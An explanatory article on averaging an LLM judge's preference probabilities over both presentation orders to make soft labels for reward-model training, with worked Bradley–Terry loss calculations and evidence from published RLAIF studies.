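# Averaging an AI judge's preferences over both presentation orders to make soft training labels

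## How two readings of a pair become one label

Swap-and-average is a way of labelling preference data with a language model. The model, acting as a judge, reads a prompt and two candidate responses and gives a probability that one of them is better. It then reads the responses in the opposite order and gives a new probability for the same response. The mean of the two probabilities becomes a training label. Developers use both orders because a judge's answer often depends on which response it reads first, and they do not want another model to learn from that effect.

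### What the labels are for

Developers use preference data late in training, after a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the classic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a model to answer questions, then collect comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. Training raises its score for the better response in each pair relative to its score for the worse one. Direct preference optimization, a later method, also needs a label for every pair, but it trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate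 reward model.

People supplied those labels at first, but human labels are expensive. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while one by a strong language model costs less than a cent. Earlier estimates show a smaller gap. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about $0.05 per judgment, against $0.75 for a human one. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the source of the labelling procedure below, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated $0.06 against $0.67. Querying the model twice doubles its cost, but the $0.06 already covers both queries.

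As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI-generated preference data as low in noise and high in bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a large dataset, but mistakes that the judge makes in the same direction every time do not, and the trained model can learn them as if they were part of what people want. Favoring a response because it is shown first, or because it is shown second, is a consistent mistake of this kind.

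### From two queries to one number

To compare two responses, i and j, the developer writes a prompt that contains instructions, perhaps a few worked examples, the text to which i and j respond, and then the two responses, numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next token (the unit of text that a language model produces, a word or part of one) is either "1" or "2". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can read off the logarithms of the probabilities for "1" and "2" without having the judge write anything.

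Suppose that i stands in first place, and that the judge gives "1" a log-probability of −0.10 and "2" one of −2.60. These correspond to probabilities of 0.905 and 0.074. They do not quite add up to one, because a little probability goes to other tokens. The softmax function repairs this by exponentiating both numbers and dividing each by their sum:

p1 = e^(−0.10) / (e^(−0.10) + e^(−2.60)) = 0.924

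So the judge prefers i with probability 0.924 when i comes first.

For the second query, the developer puts j under number 1 and i under number 2 and changes nothing else. This time "1" receives −0.50 and "2" receives −1.00, which the softmax turns into 0.622 and 0.378. Before averaging, the developer has to express both answers as probabilities for the same response. Response i is now number 2, so its probability from the second query is p2 = 0.378. Averaging the two probabilities of "1" instead would give 0.773, which measures how strongly the judge favors the first position on this pair, not which response is better.

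With both readings on the same footing, the label is their mean:

q = (p1 + p2)/2 = (0.924 + 0.378)/2 = 0.651

This is a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines such labels as estimates of the true preference probability, and notes that a threshold can turn them into hard labels, which record only a win or a loss. A threshold of one half turns 0.651 into a win for i, but it would do the same with 0.51 or 0.99, so the hard label doesn't show how close the judge found the comparison.

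The pair in the example is also a conflicting pair, because the judge picks whichever response comes first, i in the first query and j in the second. Conflicting pairs are common with weak judges and not rare with better ones. In a test on summaries, Lee and colleagues found that the largest of three versions of Google's PaLM 2 model picked the same position after a swap on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%.

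Reading token probabilities is one of several ways to get a soft label. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists two others for language-model judges: asking the same question many times and averaging the verdicts, or prompting the judge for a numerical score. Averaging over both orders works with any of these methods, and also with a judge whose training was meant to make it indifferent to order. For *Preference learning made easy* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small judge on examples that showed every pair in both orders, and they still ran it once in each order and averaged the results.

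Soft labels are harder to get from judges that reason before they answer, which Lambert says are now the more common kind. Once a judge has written out an argument for one response, its next token is nearly certain. Researchers at Anthropic met this problem early, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a language model supplied 182,831 comparisons of how harmful two responses were. When the model judged without written reasoning, they used its normalised probabilities for the two options directly as soft labels. When it reasoned first, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the researchers got better results by clamping them to between 40 and 60 percent.

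If a developer has only the judge's verdicts and no probabilities, p1 and p2 are each 0 or 1, and their mean can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The running example would get a label of exactly 0.5, which would not reflect the judge's much greater confidence in the first reading. How much information an averaged label holds therefore depends on how the developer obtained the two readings.

### The Bradley–Terry model and log-odds

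A reward model outputs scores, while the judge supplies probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects them. It gives each response a score r, and it sets the probability that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.731, and a lead of 2.5 gives 0.924. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction.

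It is often easier to work with the inverse of σ, which is called the logit or log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 when p is one half, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. In log-odds, the Bradley–Terry model becomes a subtraction, logit P(i beats j) = r_i − r_j. The two readings in the example have log-odds of −0.10 − (−2.60) = 2.5 and −1.00 − (−0.50) = −0.5, the differences between the log-probabilities that the judge gave to the two tokens.

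The formula does not include presentation order. It converts the difference between two responses' scores into one probability that i wins, and the probability that j wins must be one minus that. Saito and colleagues define position bias as a violation of this rule. If i wins with probability 0.924, as in the first query, then j should win with probability 0.076 in either position. The second query gives j 0.622, so no pair of scores can reproduce both readings.

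The reward model also receives no information about which response the judge read first. It scores one response at a time, from the prompt and that response alone. If the labels carry an order effect, the model can't represent it separately from its scores for the responses.

Statisticians have long had a remedy, which is to give order a term of its own. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply to language-model judges a version that goes back to Davidson and Beaver in 1977. In the notation used here, Δ is the quality gap, meaning how much better the judge finds i than j in log-odds once order is set aside, and b is the order effect, the log-odds that a response gains from coming first:

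logit(p1) = Δ + b
logit(p2) = Δ − b

In the example, Δ + b = 2.5 and Δ − b = −0.5, which gives Δ = 1 and b = 1.5. The judge finds i better, but the advantage of first place is larger than the difference in quality, so the swap reverses the verdict. These two equations have a solution whatever the two readings are, so a single pair cannot show whether the model is true. Testing the model requires checking whether the same b fits many pairs.

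A positive b means the judge favours the first position, and a negative b the second. Lee and colleagues found both biases in PaLM 2 models. When a model chose the same position in both orders, the largest model they tested chose the first 94% of the time and the smallest chose the second 99% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a position-bias coefficient for three more recent judges on a set of summaries. All three favour the second position, with coefficients of about −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders on 795 samples, and on 794 of them it chose the second. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on responses that contain advertising, and only GPT-5.4 had an estimated order term compatible with zero in both test conditions.

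Presentation order also affects how often a judge agrees with people, which is the measure developers care about. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a judge agreed with the human choice 63.03% of the time when the human-preferred response came first and 69.30% when it came second. Order affects human annotators too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response among its annotators, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case part of the difference reflects real quality.

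### What one can do with the two readings

Developers who know that their judge has an order effect have four main courses open to them:

1. They can average the two probabilities and train on q.
2. They can work in log-odds, and either estimate b and take it out, as Cai and colleagues do, or average the two log-odds so that +b and −b cancel.
3. They can decide that a conflicting pair expresses no preference, and drop it or count it as a tie, as Saito and colleagues did.
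4. They can skip the second query and choose the order of each pair at random, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, call balanced presentation, so that neither response has a standing advantage.

These methods produce different training data on the running example. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.651. Averaging the log-odds gives 1, or 0.731 as a probability. A judge with the same preference between the two responses but no order effect would give 0.731 in both orders. The third method gives 0.5 or no label, and the fourth gives 0.924 or 0.378, depending on a coin toss.

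The argument for the simple average is that it treats i and j alike. Each response appears first once, so position cannot favour either one. Yet the average is 0.651 rather than 0.731, and the order effect accounts for the whole difference. Label noise is error that obscures a preference without favouring either response, and a label too close to one half has much the same effect on the model trained on it. This raises the question of whether averaging removes the order effect or turns it into label noise.

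## How a soft label enters the Bradley–Terry loss

Whether averaging removes the order effect depends partly on how training uses a label such as 0.651. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the reward gap between the reward model's two scores, Δr = r_i − r_j, into a predicted probability, σ(Δr). A loss function measures how far this prediction is from the label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

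### The loss and its minimum

The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss (all logarithms here are natural):

L = −q log σ(Δr) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δr))

With q = 1, only the first term remains, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for a win by response i. With q = 0, it is the loss for a win by j. A soft label weights these two losses by q and 1 − q. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model this way and describe it as a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's output. The formula is older than language-model judges. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train on people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

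Two identities make the loss easier to read. Since −log σ(Δr) equals log(1 + e^Δr) − Δr, and −log(1 − σ(Δr)) equals log(1 + e^Δr), the expression simplifies to

L = log(1 + e^Δr) − qΔr

The derivative of the first term is σ(Δr), and the derivative of the second is −q. The gradient is therefore

dL/dΔr = σ(Δr) − q

or the predicted probability minus the label. Suppose that the reward model starts with equal scores for i and j. In the running example the gradient is 0.5 − 0.651 = −0.151, so a training step raises the score of i and lowers that of j. If the gap were already 2.5, the gradient would be 0.924 − 0.651 = 0.273, and the step would shrink the gap. The loss curves upward everywhere, so it has a single minimum, at the point where the prediction equals the label:

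Δr = logit(q)

The two readings of the running example, and the different ways of combining them, lead to quite different gaps:

| Training label | Value | Reward gap at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First reading alone (p1) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| Second reading alone (p2) | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| Averaged label (q) | 0.651 | 0.62 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.731 | 1 |
| Hard label | 1 | no minimum |

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how developers use the same loss with graded human ratings. They convert four grades of preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", into labels such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The averaged label in the example is about equal to "negligibly better", while the first reading alone would fall between the top two grades. Afsharrad and colleagues object that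 developers pick these values by hand, with no model of how people choose a grade. An averaged label is instead calculated from the judge's own probabilities, but developers still need to explain what 0.651 means when the two readings were 0.924 and 0.378.

A soft label also gives the loss a minimum above zero. For q = 0.651 the minimum is 0.647, barely below the 0.693 (log 2) that a model would get by giving each response a probability of one half. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) plots this minimum, averaged over the labels, next to the training loss. In games where players seldom score, such as Montezuma's Revenge, many pairs of clips contained no reward, so a large share of the labels were one half and the minimum was high. In Enduro the loss was more than four times the minimum, which suggests that the reward model fit the labels badly. Switching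 from hard labels to averaged ones is therefore likely to raise the training loss, and the gap between the loss and its minimum is a better measure of fit than the loss itself.

### Hard labels and clamping

With a hard label of 1, the gradient is σ(Δr) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The loss is 0.693 when the scores are equal, 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.079 at 2.5 and 0.007 at 5. If the developer rounded the soft label of 0.651 to 1, training would push the two scores apart without limit, just as it would for a pair on which the judge was 99% sure.

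In practice, other things do limit the gap. Responses share features, and if responses like i win only some of their comparisons, the best-fitting scores across all pairs stay a finite distance apart. Developers also stop training early or penalise large weights. Christiano and colleagues adjusted such a penalty to keep the loss on held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also built a 10% chance of a random answer into the predicted probabilities, reasoning that people make some mistakes however large the difference is. But these limits come from the dataset and the training set-up, and they don't restore the information about an individual pair that binarising removed.

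*Constitutional AI* contains an early comparison of hard, soft and clamped labels. For each pair, the judge applied one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. When it answered without written reasoning, its normalised probabilities worked much better as labels than zeros and ones. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning they roughly matched how often the judge was right.

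When the AI judge wrote out its reasoning first, its labels were nearly certain. Clamping these labels to between 20 and 80 percent improved the results slightly, and clamping them to between 40 and 60 percent improved them further. Without clamping, the language models Anthropic trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The evidence is mostly qualitative, since the paper gives no separate scores for the different clamps.

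The loss is lowest at a reward gap of 4.60 for a label of 0.99, 1.39 for a label of 0.8, and only 0.41 for a label of 0.6. If nearly every probability starts out close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is exactly 0.4 or 0.6. Like a hard label, such a label records which response won and almost nothing about how close the comparison was, but it gives the loss a minimum at a small gap. So the improvement can hardly have come from better information about close calls, and the finite target is the likelier explanation. However, the same reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and smaller gaps for harmlessness may have changed the balance between the two.

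### Why averaging the labels averages the losses

In the simplified loss, log(1 + e^Δr) − qΔr, the label occurs only once, multiplied by the reward gap. The loss is therefore linear in the label, and the loss for the mean of two labels is the mean of their losses:

L(q) = ½ L(p1) + ½ L(p2)

At a reward gap of 1, for example, the first reading gives a loss of 0.389 and the second a loss of 0.936. Their mean is 0.662, which is also the loss for the averaged label of 0.651.

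Three procedures therefore have the same expected objective. The developer can average the two readings, store both as separate training examples with half the weight each, or query the judge in only one order, chosen by a coin toss for each pair, and train on that reading. With all three, the expected loss for the example pair is lowest at a gap of 0.62. The procedures differ only in variance. At that gap, the averaged label gives a gradient of zero, while the single readings give −0.273 and +0.273, which cancel only over many pairs.

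Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove a general result for feedback expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If two labelling schemes give each pair the same label on average, any reward model has the same expected loss under both, a property they call feedback affinity. For example, if 80% of people would prefer the first response in a pair, a developer could label it 0.8 every time, record a win (1) with probability 0.8 and a loss (0) otherwise, or record a win with probability 0.6 and a tie (0.5) with probability 0.4. The choice would make no difference with unlimited data, but finer labels have an advantage when data is limited because they leave the model less random variation to fit.

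The theorem applies to schemes that share the same average label, but it doesn't establish that this average is correct. Liu and colleagues have to assume separately that, in their setting, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the response. In the running example, averaging, storing both readings and tossing a coin all lead to a gap of 0.62, rather than the gap of 1 that the judge's preference would produce without an order effect.

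The equivalence also fails when a nonlinear step comes before the averaging. If the developer first binarises each reading, 0.924 becomes 1 and 0.378 becomes 0, so the mean is 0.5. Clamping each reading to between 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which also average to 0.5. Averaging first and then clamping gives 0.6, which at least preserves the judge's preference for i. The log-odds mean differs from the simple average for the same reason, since the logit is nonlinear.

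### What a label of one half does

A judge that gives only verdicts will produce many labels of exactly one half, one for each pair on which its two verdicts conflict. These labels affect training by pulling the two scores together. With q = 0.5, the gradient is σ(Δr) − 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the gap Δr is zero. If the reward model already scores i higher than j by 2, the gradient is 0.381, and the next step lowers i's score and raises j's. A pair that the developer leaves out contributes no gradient.

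Keeping a pair labelled 0.5 has a different effect from dropping it when the pair shares features with others. Suppose that four pairs each contrast a response that cites its sources with one that doesn't, and that the responses don't differ in any other way. Three pairs have a label of 0.9 in favour of citing, and the fourth has a label of 0.5. If the developer keeps all four, the mean label is 0.8 and the reward model learns a gap of 1.39. If the developer drops the fourth, the mean is 0.9 and the gap is 2.20. The smaller gap is a fair summary of the evidence if the judge found the fourth pair's responses equally good, but if the order effect concealed a preference, both the label and the smaller gap are wrong.

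Christiano and colleagues let people distinguish between clips that were equally good and clips they could not compare. Pairs judged equal stayed in the dataset with a label of one half, and pairs that people could not compare were left out. The researchers considered ties informative as long as they were not too common. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that discarding ties wastes data. In their experiments, including a certain proportion of tied pairs improved the reward model even when the total number of pairs was held fixed. In both cases, though, the ties were intended as judgments of equality. A judge that picks whichever response is shown first in both orders has not rated the responses as equal, but a label of one half treats them as a tie.

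*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* notes that in direct preference optimization, a one-half label forces the language model to balance the likelihoods of the two responses, which may be unnecessary even when the responses really are equal. It proposes a loss that ignores equally preferred pairs.

### When an order effect reaches the reward model

Over a whole dataset, an order effect in the labels does not always distort the reward model. The presentation order is not part of the model's input, so the model can learn the effect as quality only if order is correlated with something in the responses.

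Suppose a developer collects comparisons between an old language model and a new one. The judge rates the two as equally good, so Δ = 0 for every pair, but the developer's script always puts the new model's response first, and the judge has an order effect of b = 1.5. The soft label for the new model is then σ(1.5) = 0.82 in every pair, and the loss is lowest when the new model's responses score 1.5 higher. The reward model can't represent presentation order, but it can detect features that distinguish the new model's writing, such as phrasing, length or layout, and it will score them as if they were worth 1.5. If the developer binarised the labels, the new model would win every comparison, and the loss would keep falling as the score gap grew.

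An order effect of 1.5 is not extreme. If we read the coefficients in *BayesJudge* as values of b, it falls between those of GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in size, though both judges favour the second position.

The order doesn't have to be completely one-sided to cause harm. If the new model's response comes first in a share f of the pairs, the average label in its favour is f σ(b) + (1 − f) σ(−b), and the gap that the reward model learns is the logit of that average:

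| Share of pairs with the new model first | Average label | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 1.50 |

At 50%, the individual labels are still wrong, half of them 0.82 and half 0.18, but nothing in the responses predicts the direction of the error. A large reward model might memorise some of these errors, but they would not produce an overall preference for either source. Swap-and-average gives every pair a label of 0.5, so the balance holds within each pair as well as across the dataset.

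Order and content are sometimes correlated in practice. In HelpSteer2-Preference, as noted above, stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Cai and colleagues report that PandaLM, a benchmark of human preferences, originally presented its responses in a one-sided order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested judges on benchmarks with the responses in their original order and then with every pair reversed. On an instruction-following benchmark, one judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 in one order and 29.6 in the other. This gap suggests that the better responses were unevenly split between the two positions, because with an even split, reversing every pair should make little difference even to a strongly biased judge's score. The researchers randomise the order when they collect reward signals for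 their own model.

Cai and colleagues tested the consequences on three benchmarks of human preferences. They took the five most order-sensitive of their 21 judges and kept every judgment made in one order but only 5% of those made in the other. They used these judgments to estimate a score for each language model that had written responses, then checked the scores against held-out human preferences. A fit that ignored both order and judge identity did markedly worse than with balanced data, while fits with an order term remained stable. The experiment estimated scores for between 5 and 20 language models and did not train a neural reward model, but a reward model trained on the same labels would also lack an order term.

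Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that if a bias depends on a feature of the response and the model has no term for it, the model's score for each response converges to quality plus bias as the developer adds comparisons. Their main example is elaboration. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content in 100% of the pairs they tried. Order effects don't normally cause this problem, because the same response can appear in either position, but they do when the developer's procedure ties position to source.

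In the example of the old and new models, adding an order term to the loss would not help either. The labels determine only the sum of the quality gap and the order effect, so a gap of 1.5 with no order effect fits them as well as a gap of 0 with an order effect of 1.5. Cai and colleagues work out when the two can be separated. Querying even one pair in both orders is enough in principle. Comparing three sources, A, B and C, with one another can also be enough, even if each pair appears in only one order, because A's true lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. If A always comes before B and C, and B always comes before C, a constant bonus for coming first is counted once in the direct comparison of A and C but twice in the sum, so the two differ by the size of the bonus.

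## The view that averaging removes the order effect

A developer who has queried every pair in both orders has enough data to estimate the order effect, but many developers see no need to because they believe averaging the two readings already removes it. For example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *ArenaRL* that scoring both orders "eliminates the bias favoring the first or second position".

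### The symmetry argument

Each response is shown first in one of the two queries, so a judge's preference for one position favors each response in one query and counts against it in the other. When the two results are averaged, two equally good responses therefore get a label of exactly one half.

If two responses are equally good, the averaged label shows no preference between them, whether the judge picks the first one shown 99% of the time or 10% of the time. This requires only that the judge's position bias be the same in both queries, and it doesn't depend on the logistic formula. Averaging therefore avoids the false preference that made the new model in the earlier example look 1.5 better than the old one.

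Averaging also corrects what Saito and colleagues define as position bias, the failure of the probabilities that two responses get when each is shown first to add up to one. In the running example, those probabilities add up to 1.546, but the averaged labels, 0.651 for i and 0.349 for j, add up to one. This holds for any two readings. If a is i's probability when i is shown first and c is j's probability when j is shown first, the label for i is (a + 1 − c)/2, the label for j is (c + 1 − a)/2, and a and c cancel in the sum. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average their judges' readings for this reason before they fit a Bradley–Terry model.

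Averaging also doesn't require the developer to estimate b. A correction that subtracts b usually assumes that b is the same for every pair, and it needs enough data to measure b well. The average works on the first pair a developer labels, and if b is 0.2 on one equal pair and 3 on another, both still get a label of one half. The log-odds mean doesn't require an estimate of b either, but it is undefined when the judge gives only verdicts, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, and a single overconfident reading can dominate it. If the two readings are 0.9999 and 0.1, the log-odds mean corresponds to a probability of 0.97, while the simple average is 0.55. The simple average may well be safer for a judge that reasons before it answers and then gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 for almost every pair.

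Finally, the averaged label keeps some of the judge's confidence. A conflicting pair with readings of 0.80 and 0.22 gets a label of 0.51, while the pair in the running example gets 0.651. Averaging only the verdicts would give both pairs 0.5. Lee and colleagues chose to read token probabilities partly because a distribution contains more information than a win or loss.

The same reasoning extends to other formats. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies judges that pick a score from a list, where the order of the list sways the choice. Swapping two items is not enough there, so the researchers rotate the list until each score has appeared in each position exactly twice. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compares pairs of texts using four prompts per pair: the original, one with the texts reversed, one with the labels "1" and "2" swapped, and one with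 both changes. The researchers align the four readings to the same text and average them, which gives 0.688 for the first text in their worked example. The extra prompts let them distinguish a preference for the number 1 from a preference for the first place. An ordinary swap cancels both preferences but can't distinguish them, because the first response is always number 1.

### When the cancellation is exact

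When two responses are not equally good, whether averaging removes the order effect depends on the scale on which the effect acts. If appearing first added a fixed amount to the probability, averaging would remove the effect completely. In the running example, the judge's preference without an order effect would be 0.651, and order would add or subtract 0.273. But a fixed amount can't be right for every pair, because a response that the judge prefers with probability 0.9 would reach 1.17 when shown first. Cai and colleagues model the order effect as acting on the log-odds, and prove that the average then still favours the better response in every pair but pulls the preference toward one half.

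Many pipelines average scores instead of probabilities, and a fixed bonus for first place is more plausible for scores. Suppose a judge rates responses from 1 to 10 and adds 2 points to whichever comes first. Without the bonus, i would get 7 and j would get 6. When i comes first, it gets 9 and j gets 6. When j comes first, it gets 8 and i gets 7, so the verdict flips. The averages are 8 for i and 7 for j, which restores the right winner and the one-point gap. The bonus fails to cancel only near the ends of the scale, since a response worth 9 can't gain 2 points.

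### Evidence from the labels

The swap became standard in evaluation before developers used it for training. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and GPT-4 compare answers by two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions. With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, although the prompt included an explicit instruction not to let the order affect the verdict.

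Wang and colleagues then tested averaging with the number of ratings held equal. One version of the judge gave six ratings per question, with the order chosen at random. The other gave three ratings in each order and averaged them. Against the majority verdict of three human annotators, balancing the orders raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.9% to 62.5% and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%. This is one of the few direct comparisons of averaging with an alternative that uses as many ratings. However, the test had only 80 questions, so the gains amount to little more than one question for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT.

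Lee and colleagues applied the swap to training labels. They measured order effects in their three PaLM 2 judges from 2023, using pairs of Reddit post summaries. The human labels in this test came only from pairs the annotators were highly confident about.

| Judge | Chose the same position after a swap | Position favoured in those cases | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | first, 94% | 78.0% |
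| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | second, 91% | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | second, 99% | 62.7% |

The direction of the order effect changes with the size of the model, so applying a correction measured on the large judge to the small one would have made the labels worse. Averaging doesn't require knowing the direction. Lee and colleagues suggest that order sensitivity is one reason the smaller judges agree less often with people.

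These figures don't show how much averaging improved the agreement. When a judge picks the same response in both orders, averaging returns that response and changes nothing. When it picks the same position in both orders, its choices conflict, and a single query in random order is right exactly half the time. Averaging can therefore raise accuracy only on conflicting pairs, and only if the more confident of the two readings tends to be right. The gain over a single query in random order can't exceed 9 points for the large judge or 28 for the extra-small judge, and it could be close to zero for both. If averaging did no better than a coin toss on conflicting pairs, the extra-small judge would have needed to be right on 79% of the other pairs to reach 62.7%, and the large judge on 84% to reach 78.0%, both of which are believable.

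Averaging over more readings doesn't automatically help either. Lee and colleagues also had the large judge write 16 different arguments in each order and averaged all 32 distributions. Agreement fell from 78.0% to 76.2% when they sampled the arguments with little randomness, and to 72.8% with the most randomness. They suspect that the sampled arguments were worse than the single most likely one. Since repetition alone made the labels worse, any benefit of the swap would have to come from balancing the two orders.

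### Evidence from trained models

The main support for this view comes from models that Lee and colleagues trained. They fitted a reward model to the averaged labels and used it to train a summariser, starting from a small PaLM 2 model that had already learned to summarise by imitating examples. They then did the same with human labels. Human evaluators ranked the summaries without knowing which labels had been used. The trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model (an average of 164 characters with AI labels, compared with 132), so the researchers also estimated win rates at equal length.

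| Source of the training signal | Win rate over the starting model | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Averaged labels from PaLM 2 L | 71% | 59% |
| Averaged labels from PaLM 2 XS | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scores from PaLM 2 XS, without pairs | 74% | 65% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the models trained on the large judge's labels as often as those trained on human labels. Results were also similar for helpful dialogue, with win rates over the starting model of 63% for AI labels and 64% for human labels. AI labels did better for harmless dialogue, where evaluators rated 88% of the responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

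The extra-small judge offers the most striking support for averaging. Its preferences followed position rather than content on more than half of all pairs, yet a summariser trained on its averaged labels beat the starting model 68% of the time. The summariser trained on the large judge's labels did so 71% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared after adjusting for length. If an order effect that mattered for training had survived the averaging, one might have expected the far more order-sensitive judge to produce a clearly worse model.

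The reward models' results complicate this picture. On held-out human preferences, the model trained on human labels was right 79.3% of the time, the one trained on the large judge's labels 74.2%, and the one trained on the extra-small judge's labels 66.4%. The last figure is higher than the extra-small judge's own agreement with people, 62.7%, as expected if many of that judge's errors were random and cancelled during training. But the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The large judge's reward model was also less accurate than the large judge itself.

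Reward-model accuracy was also a poor guide to the quality of the final model. With a short prompt and no written reasoning, the large judge agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs, and its labels produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy. With detailed instructions and written reasoning, the judge's agreement with people rose to 78.0%, but the reward model's accuracy was only 74.2%. Evaluators still preferred the summariser trained with the second set of labels 59% of the time. To find out whether averaging helps, a developer would therefore have to train the final models and have people compare them.

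Lee and colleagues report no model trained on labels from a single order. Their additional experiments vary the prompt, the size of the judge and the number of written arguments, but all of them average over both orders. The results show that averaged labels can train a good model, but not that averaging made it good.

There is reason to doubt that it was. Because the loss is linear in the label, training on one reading per pair, in random order, has the same expected objective as training on the average. With about 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset, much of the extra noise from single readings would probably have cancelled out. A fixed order could have done more damage, but only if one kind of summary had tended to come first.

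The last row of the table comes closest to a test without an order effect, because the extra-small judge rated each summary on its own, from 1 to 10, while the summariser was training. Evaluators preferred the resulting summariser to the one trained on the same judge's averaged labels 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues credit using the judge directly, which avoids a reward model that goes out of date as the summariser changes. The improvement could also come from removing the order effect, or the uncertainty that averaging replaces it with, but the experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects.

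### How the practice spread

Averaging over both orders soon became routine, though usually without keeping the soft value. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline at Tencent in which the judge, GPT-3.5, reasoned about two responses and then scored both. The pipeline repeated this with the order swapped, averaged each response's two scores, and recorded only which response had the higher average, so the reward model learned from plain wins and losses.

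The swap was useful in this dataset. Each prompt came with nine responses, one from the model that Tencent wanted to improve, four from similar models, and four from others such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the pipeline had listed them in that order, the judge's preference for a position would have become a preference for a source. Averaging prevented this, but it did not correct the judge's other errors. In a check against human labels, the averaged verdicts were right on 78% of open questions, 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the last no better than guessing. The judge tended to reward detail and style over correct answers, presumably in both positions.

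Those errors carried over to the trained model. Evaluators preferred its responses to the original model's more often than before, but the share of responses they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, or 11 of the 240 test prompts. Li and colleagues fixed much of the problem by first checking final answers against known solutions. Label accuracy rose to 80% in mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions, and the share of satisfactory responses ended 2.08 points above the original model's.

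*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google researchers, applied the averaged label to direct preference optimization. The model in training writes two responses to a prompt, PaLM 2 L compares them in both orders, and the preferred response becomes the winner in the next training step. On summaries, human evaluators preferred this model to one trained on a fixed set of human comparisons 64% of the time, preferred the other model 8% of the time, and judged the rest ties. The experiments compare fresh with stored feedback, so they offer no more evidence about averaging itself than the earlier ones do. The swap is also less necessary as a safeguard here. Both responses come from the same model at the same moment, so one source can't regularly come first, and an order effect would add noise without favouring either source.

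Guo and colleagues found that the judge's size matters much more than the earlier win rates suggested. Another language model, Gemini Pro, judged the trained model better than the starting model in 82%, 87% and 95% of comparisons when the feedback came from the extra-small, small and large judges. The trained model beat the model trained on stored human comparisons in 36%, 47% and 82%. Training used only the winner of each pair, so labels pulled toward one half can't explain why the smaller judges did worse. They must have picked worse winners, even with averaging.

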